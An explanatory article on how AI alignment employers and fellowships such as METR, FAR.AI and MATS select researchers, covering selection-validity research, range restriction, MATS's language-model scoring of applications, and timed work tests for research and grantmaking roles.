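# How AI alignment organizations assess research skills when hiring

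## The stages of a hiring process and how a selection method is judged

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider field that studies how to keep such systems from causing serious harm. Several kinds of organization hire for this work. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have safety teams. Nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and FAR.AI, a research institute, employ researchers and engineers. Some governments run institutes that test models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Funders hire grantmakers to judge other people's research plans. Fellowships are not permanent jobs, but they select people in much the same way. One of them, MATS, pairs fellows with mentors for a period of supervised research,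 and many of the other organizations then hire its alumni.

Research ability becomes clear over projects that last months or years, but all these employers have to decide on a few hours of evidence, or a few days at most. So they rely on indirect evidence such as a CV, a test, a conversation, a former colleague's opinion or a short period of paid work. Psychologists who study hiring have methods for testing whether such evidence predicts job performance, some of which date back to the early twentieth century.

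### Two published sequences

According to METR's *Careers* page, candidates should expect some subset of five steps: a code screen, one or more take-home work tests, technical interviews or assessments, behavioral interviews, and an in-person work trial of about two days. In a work test, the candidate does a task resembling the job in a fixed time, usually at home, and the employer scores it. In a behavioral interview, the employer asks how the candidate acted in past situations. In a work trial, the candidate joins the team temporarily before either side commits. METR pays for tests and trials, subject to visa and other restrictions, and reimburses travel.

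FAR.AI has advertised a shorter sequence for research engineers: a 72-minute programming assessment, two interviews with technical staff, and a paid trial of up to a week. For senior research engineers, it adds a short screening call and lengthens the trial to one or two weeks. Candidates who can't take that much time off may get a different test of fit.

Both lists put the least expensive steps first. A programming test marked by software costs the employer almost nothing per extra candidate, while a trial takes up days of colleagues' time, so only a few people reach it. This order is economical, but it makes the process hard to check afterwards, because the employer only learns how the candidates who got through perform.

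### Validity, criterion and AUC

The predictive validity of a selection method is the correlation between candidates' scores before hiring and their performance afterwards. A correlation of 0 means the score doesn't help rank candidates, and 1 means it predicts performance exactly. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in performance that the score accounts for. A validity of 0.5, which would be very good for a single method, accounts for 25% of the variation, and 0.3 accounts for 9%.

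The later measure of performance is called the criterion. In most studies it is a supervisor's rating; for a fellowship it might be a mentor's. A validity figure shows how well a selection method predicts that particular measure, and ratings are noisy. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, assume that two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate at about 0.60. If so, even a perfect measure of true performance would correlate only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.60) with one supervisor's rating. Psychologists therefore usually divide the observed correlation by that square root, which raises it by 29%. The corrected number estimates how well the test would predict an error-free rating.

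When an outcome is yes or no, such as whether an applicant got an offer, analysts often use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a score predicts it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 if every successful applicant scores higher than every unsuccessful one.

### Range restriction

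Suppose an employer tests every applicant, hires only the top 5% of scorers, and a year later compares their scores with their job performance. The correlation will be much lower than it would have been among all applicants, because the people hired all scored about the same. This effect is called range restriction.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let $r$ be the correlation among all applicants, and let $u$ be the spread (standard deviation) of test scores among those hired, divided by the spread among all applicants. The correlation among those hired is

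$$r_{\text{hired}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 + (u^2 - 1)\,r^2}}$$

For normally distributed scores, Sackett and colleagues give $u = 0.37$ when the employer hires the top 5%. With $r = 0.5$, the numerator is 0.185 and the denominator is about 0.886, so the correlation among those hired is about 0.21. The test accounts for 25% of the variation in performance among all applicants, but about 4% among those hired.

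Performance still depends on the test score exactly as much as before, but the people hired differ little in score. They vary as widely as the applicants in everything else that affects performance (persistence, luck with projects, a good supervisor), so those factors now explain most of the differences between them. The test was still well worth using, because people in the top 5% score about two standard deviations above the average applicant. With a correlation of 0.5, the hired group therefore performs about one standard deviation better than a random draw would have. An employer looking only at its own staff can't see this gain. With 50 hires, the sampling error on a correlation of 0.21 is about 0.14, so the employer could easily find a correlation of zero and conclude that the test was worthless.

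Real employers rarely decide on one score, and combining scores can further lower a test's correlation with performance among those hired. Someone hired despite a poor test score was strong in something else, such as an interview or a paper, so among those hired, low test scores go with strength elsewhere. Suppose a test and an interview are uncorrelated among applicants, each correlates 0.5 with performance, and the employer hires the top 5% on the sum of the two scores. Among those hired, the two scores have a correlation of about −0.76, and the test's correlation with performance falls to about 0.12, lower than if the employer had used the test alone.

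The usual correction would not account for this. The spread of test scores among the hired is still about three quarters of what it was among applicants, so the formula above gives an expected correlation of 0.40. An analyst who found 0.12 instead might well blame the test. Correcting the estimate requires knowing what else the employer selected on and how heavily it counted, which is often unrecorded.

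### What personnel psychologists have found

For decades, the standard summary of research on predicting job performance was Schmidt and Hunter (1998), which pooled earlier meta-analyses (statistical combinations of many studies). In it, work samples, which are tests that consist of job tasks, had a correlation of 0.54 with job performance, and tests of general cognitive ability had a correlation of 0.51. Both figures were corrected for noisy ratings and range restriction.

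Sackett and colleagues reexamined the corrections and found many of them too large. A second paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compares the old and new estimates. The last column below gives the value that validity should exceed in about nine settings out of ten.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues | Low end across settings |
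|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Estimated validity fell by 0.21 for work samples and by 0.20 for cognitive tests. Work samples dropped from first to fourth, and structured interviews moved to the top. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same planned questions and interviewers score the answers against a set scale. The methods that did best are mostly built around a particular job, while general measures of ability or personality did worse.

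Validity also varies widely around these averages. For structured interviews, it ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, so a particular employer's interview could predict performance very well or only weakly. The figures also describe each method used alone. When Sackett and colleagues averaged over all combinations of one to five common methods, the mean validity was 0.47 on the new figures and 0.51 on the old, a much smaller drop than one would expect from the table.

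### The dispute over the corrections

The argument depends on how researchers collect their data. In some studies, they score applicants, the employer hires partly on those scores, and the researchers later measure the performance of those hired. In others, called concurrent studies, they test people who already work for the employer. About 80% of the studies in this literature are concurrent.

A concurrent study gives the new test to current employees, who were hired by some other route, so their scores are still spread out. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if an employer had hired the top 5% on another measure that correlates 0.5 with the new test, the spread of scores on the new test would fall only to 0.89 of the spread among applicants. If the employer had hired the top 5% on the test itself, it would fall to 0.37. Earlier meta-analysts estimated this restriction from the minority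 of studies where they could measure it, which were studies of applicants, and then applied the correction to every study. One European meta-analysis of cognitive tests had estimates of restriction for 20 of its 120 studies, some of them based on hiring rates instead of measured scores. The correction raised its average validity from 0.40 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees.

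In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran defend the old practice. They argue that cognitive tests show similar raw correlations in both kinds of study, so the restriction must be similar too. Sackett, Berry and colleagues reply in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that the comparison has to separate studies in which the test influenced hiring from those in which it did not. A 1984 review that did separate them found average correlations of 0.34 for current employees, 0.30 for applicants when the employer ignored the test, and 0.26 when the employer used it. The correlations are in the expected order, though the gaps are modest.

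Kulikowski argues in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that employers have long regarded cognitive ability as one of the best predictors of performance, so it is risky to assume that current employees were hired without any similar test of it. He also objects that the revised estimate does not account for how complex the jobs were.

Sackett and colleagues seem to have the better case on range restriction. Both sides accept the formulas, but the old corrections are valid only if most of the employees in these studies were hired very selectively using something close to the new test. That could be true for some cognitive tests, but it is hard to believe for the whole literature.

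Much of this matters little for research hiring, though. Neither METR nor FAR.AI lists a general cognitive test among its steps, and the lower figure for work samples comes from a newer meta-analysis that applied no range-restriction correction. It covered 54 studies and found a raw correlation of 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for noisy ratings. A critic could argue that it needs a range-restriction correction too, but 98% of its studies tested current employees, so the correction would probably be small.

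The criticism most relevant to research jobs concerns the criterion. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes cite a large US Army study in which cognitive ability had a validity of only 0.15 for ratings by supervisors and peers, but 0.65 for soldiers' general proficiency at their work. Sackett and colleagues accept that their conclusions cover only supervisors' ratings of overall performance. A test can therefore look weak because the rating it is meant to predict leaves out much of what the test measures.

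Later evidence mostly points to lower correlations between cognitive tests and job performance, at least when performance is measured by overall ratings. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, a meta-analysis by a team that included Sackett, found a raw correlation of 0.16 and a corrected one of 0.22. It used only studies from this century, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, also found overcorrection, which they attribute to using national test norms instead of the spread of scores among recent local applicants. Critics of the lower estimates still defend using the tests in hiring and admissions, as in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), whose six authors include Ones and Viswesvaran.

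### How far this carries over to research jobs

These figures probably apply poorly to research jobs. More of the literature covers simpler jobs, because they have more employees and so give larger samples. Performance ratings are also less reliable for complex work, with a correlation between two raters of about 0.48, against 0.60 for simple jobs. A research manager's rating of a new hire is therefore likely to be a poor measure of performance, which will make every selection method look less predictive than it is. If Kulikowski is right about complexity, the average for cognitive ability could also be too low for research jobs.

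Work samples only make sense for people who already have the skill being tested. They therefore suit a nonprofit hiring an experienced engineer better than a fellowship, which aims partly to find people who will learn fast.

It seems safer to borrow the general finding that tests built around the job tend to beat general ones, along with the warning that their quality varies widely between employers. Sackett and colleagues recommend using meta-analyses to identify methods that may be useful, and advise against taking a figure from them for any particular employer. To find out whether its own work test predicts job performance, an alignment organization has to track how its own hires perform, and range restriction complicates this for the reasons described above.

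### The MATS applications

The only large dataset of this kind in AI safety comes from MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. MATS takes about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a forum comment by someone inside the organization.

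The analyses, MATS (2026), are web pages dated 10 May 2026 that cover the sixth to tenth cohorts. They have no named author and have not been peer reviewed. They look like working notes for the organization's own use, because the writer recommends changes for the next round of selection and records software bugs. One note ends "Saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI coding agent did some of the work. MATS has apparently not commented on them in public. There are 31 separate analyses with no overall correction for the number of comparisons, so some apparent findings will be due to chance. In place of a correction, the writer relies on whether a result recurs across cohorts, and warns against trusting results from a single cohort. According to the forum comment, mentors' ratings of fellows have risen consistently over time, but in these analyses the ratings are flat from the sixth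 cohort to the ninth.

About 2,200 people applied to the tenth cohort, in summer 2026. It was the first for which MATS reviewed applications centrally; before that, each research stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared project area) had reviewed its own. Selection ran in three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose tracks, such as empirical research or policy. A large language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum bar.
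2. A language model scored the remaining applications against written rubrics. On the empirical track the composite score was 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. Research skills counted in full if the experience was directly relevant, at 85% if adjacent and at 60% if distant. The top 600 or so went on.
3. Applicants applied to particular streams, and each stream ranked its own. About 120 people got offers and about 63 went on a waiting list.

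MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* contains an example of range restriction. The composite score predicts whether at least one stream ranked the applicant. Its AUC is 0.82 over the whole empirical pool and 0.68 among applicants who reached the third stage.

The composite's real ability to identify the people mentors would want presumably lies between 0.68 and 0.82. The 0.82 is too high because MATS used the composite to decide who reached the streams, so applicants rejected on their score had almost no chance of being ranked. The 0.68 is probably too low because the weakest scorers had already been removed. To measure it properly, MATS would have to send some randomly chosen low scorers to the mentors.

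A ranking is also a selection decision, made by mentors who have read the application, and doesn't measure how good the fellow's research turns out to be. In May 2026, MATS had no ratings of research by the tenth cohort, which had only just started. It did have mentors' ratings for the previous four cohorts, but applications predict those much less well than they predict rankings. The contents of an application explain at most about a quarter of the variation in the ratings, and scores on CodeSignal, a commercial programming test, are almost unrelated to them.

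## CVs, degrees, publications and portfolios

Most applicants for alignment jobs are rejected at the first screen, when a person, or more recently a language model, reviews their application. MATS asks for the applicant's background, short written answers and contact details for two references, whom it contacts later. Other employers ask for a CV and a covering note. Many applicants also point to a portfolio of public work, such as papers, code, research posts and replications (attempts to reproduce a published result).

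### What an application shows

A doctorate is evidence that someone kept a research project going for years and finished it. An employer can't easily tell from the degree how many of the ideas came from the supervisor, or whether someone who did well in condensed matter physics will do well at experiments on language models. Requiring one would also have removed nearly three quarters of applicants to the ninth MATS cohort, since only 28% had a doctoral-level education, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Education doesn't seem to predict much among those who get in, either. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, no feature of the application strongly predicted mentors' ratings in all three cohorts studied, though range restriction affects these figures too.

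Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team says it especially wants mission alignment, agency and teamwork, and it doesn't name a degree. It tells applicants that they don't necessarily need to be experienced researchers, because some roles depend more on engineering skill. Its researchers must be fairly skilled engineers.

The rest of a CV mostly lists jobs. Years of experience are easy to count, but their correlation with job performance was only 0.07 in the meta-analyses described above. A job at a well-known employer shows that the employer once chose the candidate, which is useful if it chose well and was looking for similar skills.

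Publications show that a candidate can take a question to a finished result. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that reviewers' scores for publication record help to predict which MATS fellows publish later. But an author list doesn't show who had the idea or who ran the experiments. A student in a large, well-funded lab can also collect several coauthorships in the time that someone working alone needs for one paper.

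A portfolio can make up for a missing record. Rohin Shah, who leads the Google DeepMind team, once cited Matthew Rahtz's public write-up of reproducing a deep reinforcement learning paper. By the standard Shah had used to choose interns for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, that post alone was easily enough for an interview and nearly enough for an offer. He thought it would have earned an interview at DeepMind too.

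A good write-up of a replication shows how the writer worked out why the numbers didn't match, which is a large part of empirical research. Shah's remark predates today's coding agents, which can write much of the code for a replication. A working repository is therefore probably weaker evidence than it was, and the account of what went wrong matters more. Portfolios also favor people who can afford to do unpaid work.

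Written answers are mostly evidence of motivation, which Google DeepMind finds especially hard to judge from a CV. It strongly encourages applicants to include a note with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and one on why they want to join. A staff member reads the note, and the team asks for blunt language and real reasons. People who already know how alignment researchers talk about AI risk have an advantage in writing these answers, whether or not they are better at research, and AI models have made fluent answers easy to produce.

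### What hiring managers say they want

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Many described a shortage of senior people who can supervise. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of mentoring drops, so even organizations with money to spend look for people who need little supervision. For the same reason, they are very afraid of hiring mistakes. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgment they know, and put both well above credentials, interviews and even publications.

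The interviewees also named skills that a CV shows poorly. One is research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, which MATS calls perhaps the most essential and elusive skill. Technical organizations want people who can find their way around a large codebase and know when quick code is good enough. For governance roles, the main gap is knowledge of how government works in practice, which people mostly acquire by working in it. The largest AI companies usually give the jobs that put safety methods into production to their own engineers, so an outside applicant's CV may hardly matter for those jobs.

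More than ten hiring managers told BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk, that they wanted people who can own and lead work independently and who care about AI risk. A strong track record could be years of professional experience or "a few impressive projects", and it could come from outside AI safety. BlueDot's sample profile of a research lead is more conventional, with publications, collaborations and a reputation as an expert in the field.

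Neither set of interviews is a proper survey. MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions, chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, and had few interviews on governance. BlueDot's profiles are composites. Both organizations also have an interest in their findings. MATS concludes that fellowships are a crucial hiring pipeline, and BlueDot's article ends by recommending its own course as a signal of motivation. The demand for independence is still believable because it appears in both sets of interviews and follows from the lack of supervisors. But interviews can't show whether the qualities managers say they value are the ones that get candidates through screening.

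### Eighty-five applicants for one engineering job

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports a movement from which many AI safety organizations recruit, looked at its own records to see which applicants for an engineering job got through. The job was not in alignment research.

| Stage | Took part | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of applications | 85 | 48 | 57% |
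| Screening interview | 48 | 45 | 94% |
| Trial task | 35 | 8 | 23% |

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) recorded six features from applicants' CVs and LinkedIn profiles: years of experience, highest degree, number of typos, whether any job title had included "senior", whether any had included "manager", and whether the applicant had worked at Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix or Google. It used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of passing each hiring stage when the others stayed fixed. No feature had a clear effect at any stage, and CEA concluded that traditional qualifications were almost uncorrelated with getting an offer.

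The sample is too small to support that conclusion. In the model for the trial task, each step up in degree multiplied the odds of passing by 0.82, but the confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 2.85, so the true effect could be anything from cutting the odds by about 80% to nearly tripling them. Only eight people passed that task, and only seven of the 85 applicants had worked at a FAANG company. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten successes per feature in a model like this one. Even a simple correlation test on 85 people would miss a true correlation of 0.2 between a qualification and success more than half the time at the usual 5% threshold.

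Eighty-five applicants are enough to show that qualifications alone don't determine who passes. Some very experienced people failed, including some from prestigious employers, and some with little experience or formal education succeeded. The estimate for years of experience is fairly precise at the first stage, where each extra year multiplied the odds of passing by 1.01, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.08. Ten more years would therefore multiply the odds by between 0.6 and 2.2, which fits the weak relationship in the meta-analyses.

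CEA didn't claim its analysis was rigorous, but the result is useful for its purpose, which was to find out whether CEA could automate the first reading of applications. A model with all six features correctly identified 56% of the applicants who had passed the first reading and 76% of those who had failed it, even though CEA tested the model on the same applicants it had used to build it. A screener who relied on the model would have rejected nearly half of the people CEA wanted to interview.

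### How MATS scores an application

MATS automated much more of its screen, using the language model described above to read the applications instead of counting features. It passed 1,991 of 2,203 applicants in a lenient first stage, then cut about 60% of those using a composite score.

To produce the score, the model sorts the skills and topics in an applicant's CV into three levels, as MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* describes. "Familiar" means the applicant has met the topic but gives no evidence of using it, "Applied" means concrete use in a project or job, and "Expert" means substantial experience with strong evidence, such as publications or leadership. A longer rubric then turns the material into scores for research skills ($R$), machine learning engineering ($E$), software engineering ($W$), mathematics ($M$) and soft skills ($S$), on a scale from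 0 to 4. On the empirical track, the composite is

$$C = 0.50\,mR + 0.35\,(0.50E + 0.30W + 0.20M) + 0.15\,S$$

where $m$ is the relevance multiplier (1 for direct, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant experience).

A hypothetical physicist who has published simulation work and trained a few small models might score 3 for research skills, 2 for machine learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her technical score is 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7. If the model labels her research "adjacent", her composite is 1.275 + 0.945 + 0.45 = 2.67. Empirical applicants who reached the streams averaged 2.46.

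She would get 2.90 with the label "direct" and 2.30 with "distant", so the label alone can move her from well above that average to below it. She couldn't make up the difference with technical skill, because a distant label and perfect scores on all three technical attributes would give her only 2.75. For someone changing fields, the model's relevance label matters more than any rating it gives her programming.

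MATS chose the weights by judgment. *Are the composite weights right?* later compared them with the streams' rankings. Weights fitted to the rankings were 0.57 for research skills, 0.23 for mathematics, 0.15 for software engineering, 0.05 for soft skills and 0 for machine learning engineering. The fitted weights raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.71 on the data used to fit them, so the gain on new data is probably smaller. Weighting all five equally did as well as the official weights.

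The zero for machine learning engineering may understate that score's value, because it had the largest weight of the three technical scores in deciding who reached the streams. Selecting people on a sum makes its parts look less useful than they are, as in the earlier example of a test and an interview. MATS also concluded that the relevance multipliers are close to optimal, but for distant experience it tried only values between 0.4 and 0.7, so it never tested removing the penalty.

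The rubric for policy and governance applicants replaces technical execution with analytical communication and covers both policy relevance and technical relevance. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports an AUC of 0.71 for policy and strategy applicants and 0.75 for technical governance applicants, both over the whole pool.

### How well the score predicts mentors' choices

The composite's AUC was 0.82 over all 1,683 empirical applicants and 0.68 among the 791 who reached the streams. The 0.82 figure is partly circular for the reason given above, and readers can calculate how much that matters from the counts in MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*

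Streams ranked 147 applicants, and the AUC compares each of them with each of the 1,536 others, 892 of whom never reached a stream. Suppose MATS had given every applicant a random number, sent the 791 with the highest numbers to the streams, and let mentors rank 147 of them without seeing the numbers. The random number would have an AUC of 0.5 among the 791 but about 0.79 over the whole pool, because every ranked applicant would have a higher number than the 892 who never reached a stream. A score with no predictive value can therefore have an AUC close to 0.82 if it also decides who reaches the streams.

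The actual screening let some low-scoring applicants through, so the 0.82 isn't circular to that extent. MATS writes that applicants in the lowest three fifths by composite score essentially never reached the last stage, but its own table shows that 16%, 30% and 31% of those three groups did. Some of them came in through other routes or tracks.

The 0.68 is better evidence, but the relationship is modest. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 people in the last stage into tenths by score. From lowest to highest, the streams ranked 19%, 7%, 30%, 2%, 28%, 16%, 26%, 28%, 35% and 38% of them. The trend is upward but very uneven. The commentary nonetheless describes a strong floor, below which almost nobody gets ranked, and recommends a cutoff around the 30th to 40th percentile. A cutoff at the 30th would have removed about a quarter (32) of the 130 people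 the streams ranked.

Mentors' rankings are also only one outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream that gave applicants a five-hour research engineering test, designed without reference to MATS's rubric. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and the test score for 87 people, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. Range restriction probably lowers that figure, but the result rules out a strong relationship among the people mentors were choosing between.

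Human reviewers may still judge applications better than the simplest automated method. MATS had the model sort the CVs of fellows from the eighth and ninth cohorts, then compared the skill counts at each level with reviewers' original scores for the same applications. The counts explained about 5% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, while the human scores explained about 17%. MATS didn't rerun the full rubric on those CVs, so the comparison only shows that counting skills on a CV works less well than having a person read the application.

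### The model's recommendations to streams

The language model also gave each stream a recommendation on each applicant: strong advance, lean advance, lean reject or strong reject. The streams saw these recommendations and made their own decisions. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares the recommendations with the decisions for 9,143 pairs of applicant and stream.

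| Recommendation | Pairs | Ranked by the stream | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Either kind of reject | 803 | 6 | 0.7% |

When the model recommended advancing an applicant, the stream ranked that applicant only 3.0% of the time. This rate has to be low, because a stream might get 200 applications and rank five people. But the model had recommended advancing 97.7% of the applicants whom streams ranked, which MATS takes as a sign that the model works well as a first filter.

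That second figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because the model recommended advancing 91% of all pairs, and a random 91% would have included about 91% of the rankings. The rejections were informative, since they included only six ranked applicants when chance would have put about 23 there, but they saved mentors only 9% of the reading. The strong recommendations were more useful, as they covered less than a quarter of the pairs and nearly half of the rankings. Some of this agreement may have arisen because the model's advice influenced the mentors who read it.

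All six mistaken rejections came from three of the 46 streams. One stream ranked three of the 11 applicants the model had recommended rejecting, and another ranked two of 242. The model apparently represented the preferences of the mentors in those streams poorly.

### Credentials, missed candidates and the need for a cheap filter

Critics of this kind of screening argue that it rewards people who have already had opportunities. Someone without a supervisor, a well-known employer or a paper has little to put in the fields the rubric scores, however capable they are. Organizations broadly accept the point. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook, including technical researchers with no machine learning experience. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes one applicant who had no such experience on their résumé and got a place in the OpenAI safety team's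 stream. Such cases can't show how many similar people the screen turned away.

MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* has some evidence on that, because it follows several groups that advanced despite their composite scores. In one group, 14 people had failed the screen but scored in the top tenth on a coding test, and streams ranked five of them (36%). The analysis compares them with the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced normally, none of whom any stream ranked, and concludes that the exception clearly added value. That comparison is lopsided. The lowest scorers had an average composite of 0.06, which looks more like missing data than weak applicants, while the coding-test group averaged 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone in the last stage. The coding-test group's 36% is also higher than the 19% for everyone in that stage, but with 14 people the difference could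 easily be chance.

Another group had trained with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who runs his own selection alongside MATS's. Nine of these trainees passed the composite and 14 did not. Streams ranked five of the nine and eight of the 14, nearly the same rate, so the composite didn't help predict rankings among these people, who had already impressed a researcher. Nanda may have ranked some of them himself, so this isn't an independent check on his judgment.

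The most useful group is probably the 118 applicants whom MATS added to the last stage because the model had recommended them to particular streams. Their average composite was 2.25, and the streams ranked 13 of them (11%). Mentors evidently wanted some people below the normal cutoff, though fewer than above it.

Screeners reply that they can't read everything properly. Spending ten minutes on each of MATS's 2,203 applications would take one person 367 hours, or about nine working weeks. Streams would also have far more candidates than they could interview. A quick filter can be worth using even if it ranks people poorly, as long as it does better than chance and the organization has a rough idea of the good candidates it screens out.

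Suppose a screen keeps the top 40% of applicants, as the composite did, and scores follow bell curves of equal width for the applicants mentors would want and for everyone else. The screen would then keep about 82% of the applicants mentors would want if its AUC were 0.82, and about 64% if it were 0.68. A lottery would keep 40%. On these assumptions the composite is well worth using, but it still turns away about 18% to 36% of the applicants mentors would want.

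The reply therefore justifies having a filter, but not filtering on credentials. A distant-relevance label takes the screener no effort to apply and may do more than any other component to keep out people from other fields. In its current application process, MATS has empirical candidates who pass the first stage take one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical implementation before they choose streams. This gives people with thin records an earlier chance to show what they can do.

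## Timed written work tests for research and grantmaking roles

Applicants for research and grantmaking jobs often take a written work test after the first screen, many of them before anyone has spoken to them. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours tells job seekers in *High-impact roles hire differently* to expect a series of these tests from the employers it recommends.

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, has written about its work tests at unusual length. It has directed more than $5 billion in grants since 2014, according to its 2026 job posting *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. Its main areas include AI safety research and AI policy, and it also gives a work test to applicants for its technical AI safety team.

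### Choosing the task and the time limit

The employer first picks a part of the job that can be done in a few hours. At Coefficient Giving, an applicant for a communications job might draft a reply to a reporter. An applicant for a research job might use a set of documents to build a cost-effectiveness model, which estimates how much good a given amount of money would do.

When hiring a research communicator, Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities, based its tests on the essential and desirable skills listed in the job description. Reviewers scored answers against the same skills, and the team checked that each task was representative of the work.

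A realistic task can favor insiders. Someone who already knows the organizations and arguments in AI safety will write a better assessment of a grant proposal in two hours than an equally able newcomer. The employer can supply reading material to reduce this advantage, but applicants then spend part of the test reading it.

Some employers enforce the time limit with software and others trust applicants to keep to it. For one of its 2018 tests, in which applicants wrote up notes of a conversation, Open Philanthropy said only that people had historically spent two to eight hours. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a pseudonymous applicant's account, reports spending 22 hours on that application, including 16 on this test. Three others told the applicant they had spent 8, 16 and 24 hours. Scores on a test like this depend partly on how much free time applicants have.

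The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a nonprofit, tried both timed and untimed tests while hiring a research analyst and an operations analyst. Research candidates got one assignment with a fixed 120 minutes and another with no limit, which EAF kept small so that extra time would help little. EAF had worried that time pressure would ruin people's work, but it saw little sign of that and now leans towards using only timed tests. It also found that it had set so much work that candidates could only produce adequate answers. A test with too many parts mostly rewards speed, so employers that want to see candidates' best work need to set fewer tasks.

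### Scoring the answers

A scoring guide lists the qualities the employer wants and describes a weak, adequate and strong answer for each. Specific criteria are easier to mark consistently than "good judgment". For example, a grader can check whether a memo includes the strongest objection to its own recommendation, or a range for an uncertain number.

EAF had the candidates' potential supervisor mark one subtask for all candidates before starting the next, so that a strong first answer would be less likely to raise a candidate's other marks. A second person judged each submission as a whole. EAF later thought it should have explained better what a very good answer required. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, seems to have done this in 2023, as an anonymous candidate reported on Glassdoor that they received the criteria before a timed test on a policy question.

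According to Giving What We Can's *Hiring retrospective*, the organization used short questions on its application form to cut about 145 applicants to 24, then a two-hour work test to cut the 24 to five. It didn't write a scoring guide for the short questions, which one of its researchers called an oversight. It scored the work test more carefully, but only about a sixth of applicants got that far.

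Many employers hide names from graders. Hunt (2021), Open Philanthropy's recruiting manager, writes in *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* that she stopped asking for cover letters in most cases because their formatting made them hard to anonymize. Applicants typed answers into a form instead. Rethink Priorities evaluates all applications blind, including those from its own employees. EAF revealed names only after making its initial first-stage decisions, and then allowed itself to add candidates but not remove any.

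Hiding applicants' names stops graders from favoring people they know, which is a risk in a small field, but graders can still tell from the writing which ideas and vocabulary an applicant has picked up. Someone also pointed EAF to evidence that blind review can lead to fewer women being hired, and EAF took this as some reason to stop grading blind.

### Graders and the pass mark

Two people marking the same memo will often disagree, which matters most near the pass mark. Suppose that two graders' marks correlate at 0.60, the figure Sackett and colleagues assume for supervisors' ratings, and that the employer passes the top 20%, about the share that passed Giving What We Can's test. If scores follow bell curves, a single grader would fail about 38% of the applicants whose average mark from a very large number of graders would put them in the top 20%.

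Averaging two graders helps. If their marks correlate at $r$, the reliability of the average (its correlation with the average from another pair of graders) is

$$\frac{2r}{1+r} = \frac{1.2}{1.6} = 0.75$$

and the share of deserving applicants who fail drops to about 29%. The second grader doubles the work, though, and grading a full round can already take a week, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026). An employer short of time could give a second grader only the answers close to the pass mark, where another opinion can change the result.

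According to Hunt, Open Philanthropy set its pass mark beforehand and generally advanced only people who met it. EAF chose its first-stage cutoff after looking at the spread of scores and the borderline cases. A fixed standard makes it harder to make exceptions for favored applicants, but the employer needs to know in advance what a good answer looks like, so both organizations had people try the tests first. EAF had a staff member in a similar role do the operations test to set a benchmark, and two outsiders try the research assignments. Open Philanthropy paid "work test testers" and sometimes went through several versions of a test in a year before it was satisfied.

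### What a few hours can and can't show

Most employers use these tests to measure reasoning, judgment and clear writing, with some weight on speed. A memo written in two hours shows whether the writer can find the most important consideration, weigh the evidence against it, say how confident they are and finish on time. Grantmakers use these skills in much of their work, because a grant investigation is a short research project that ends in a recommendation.

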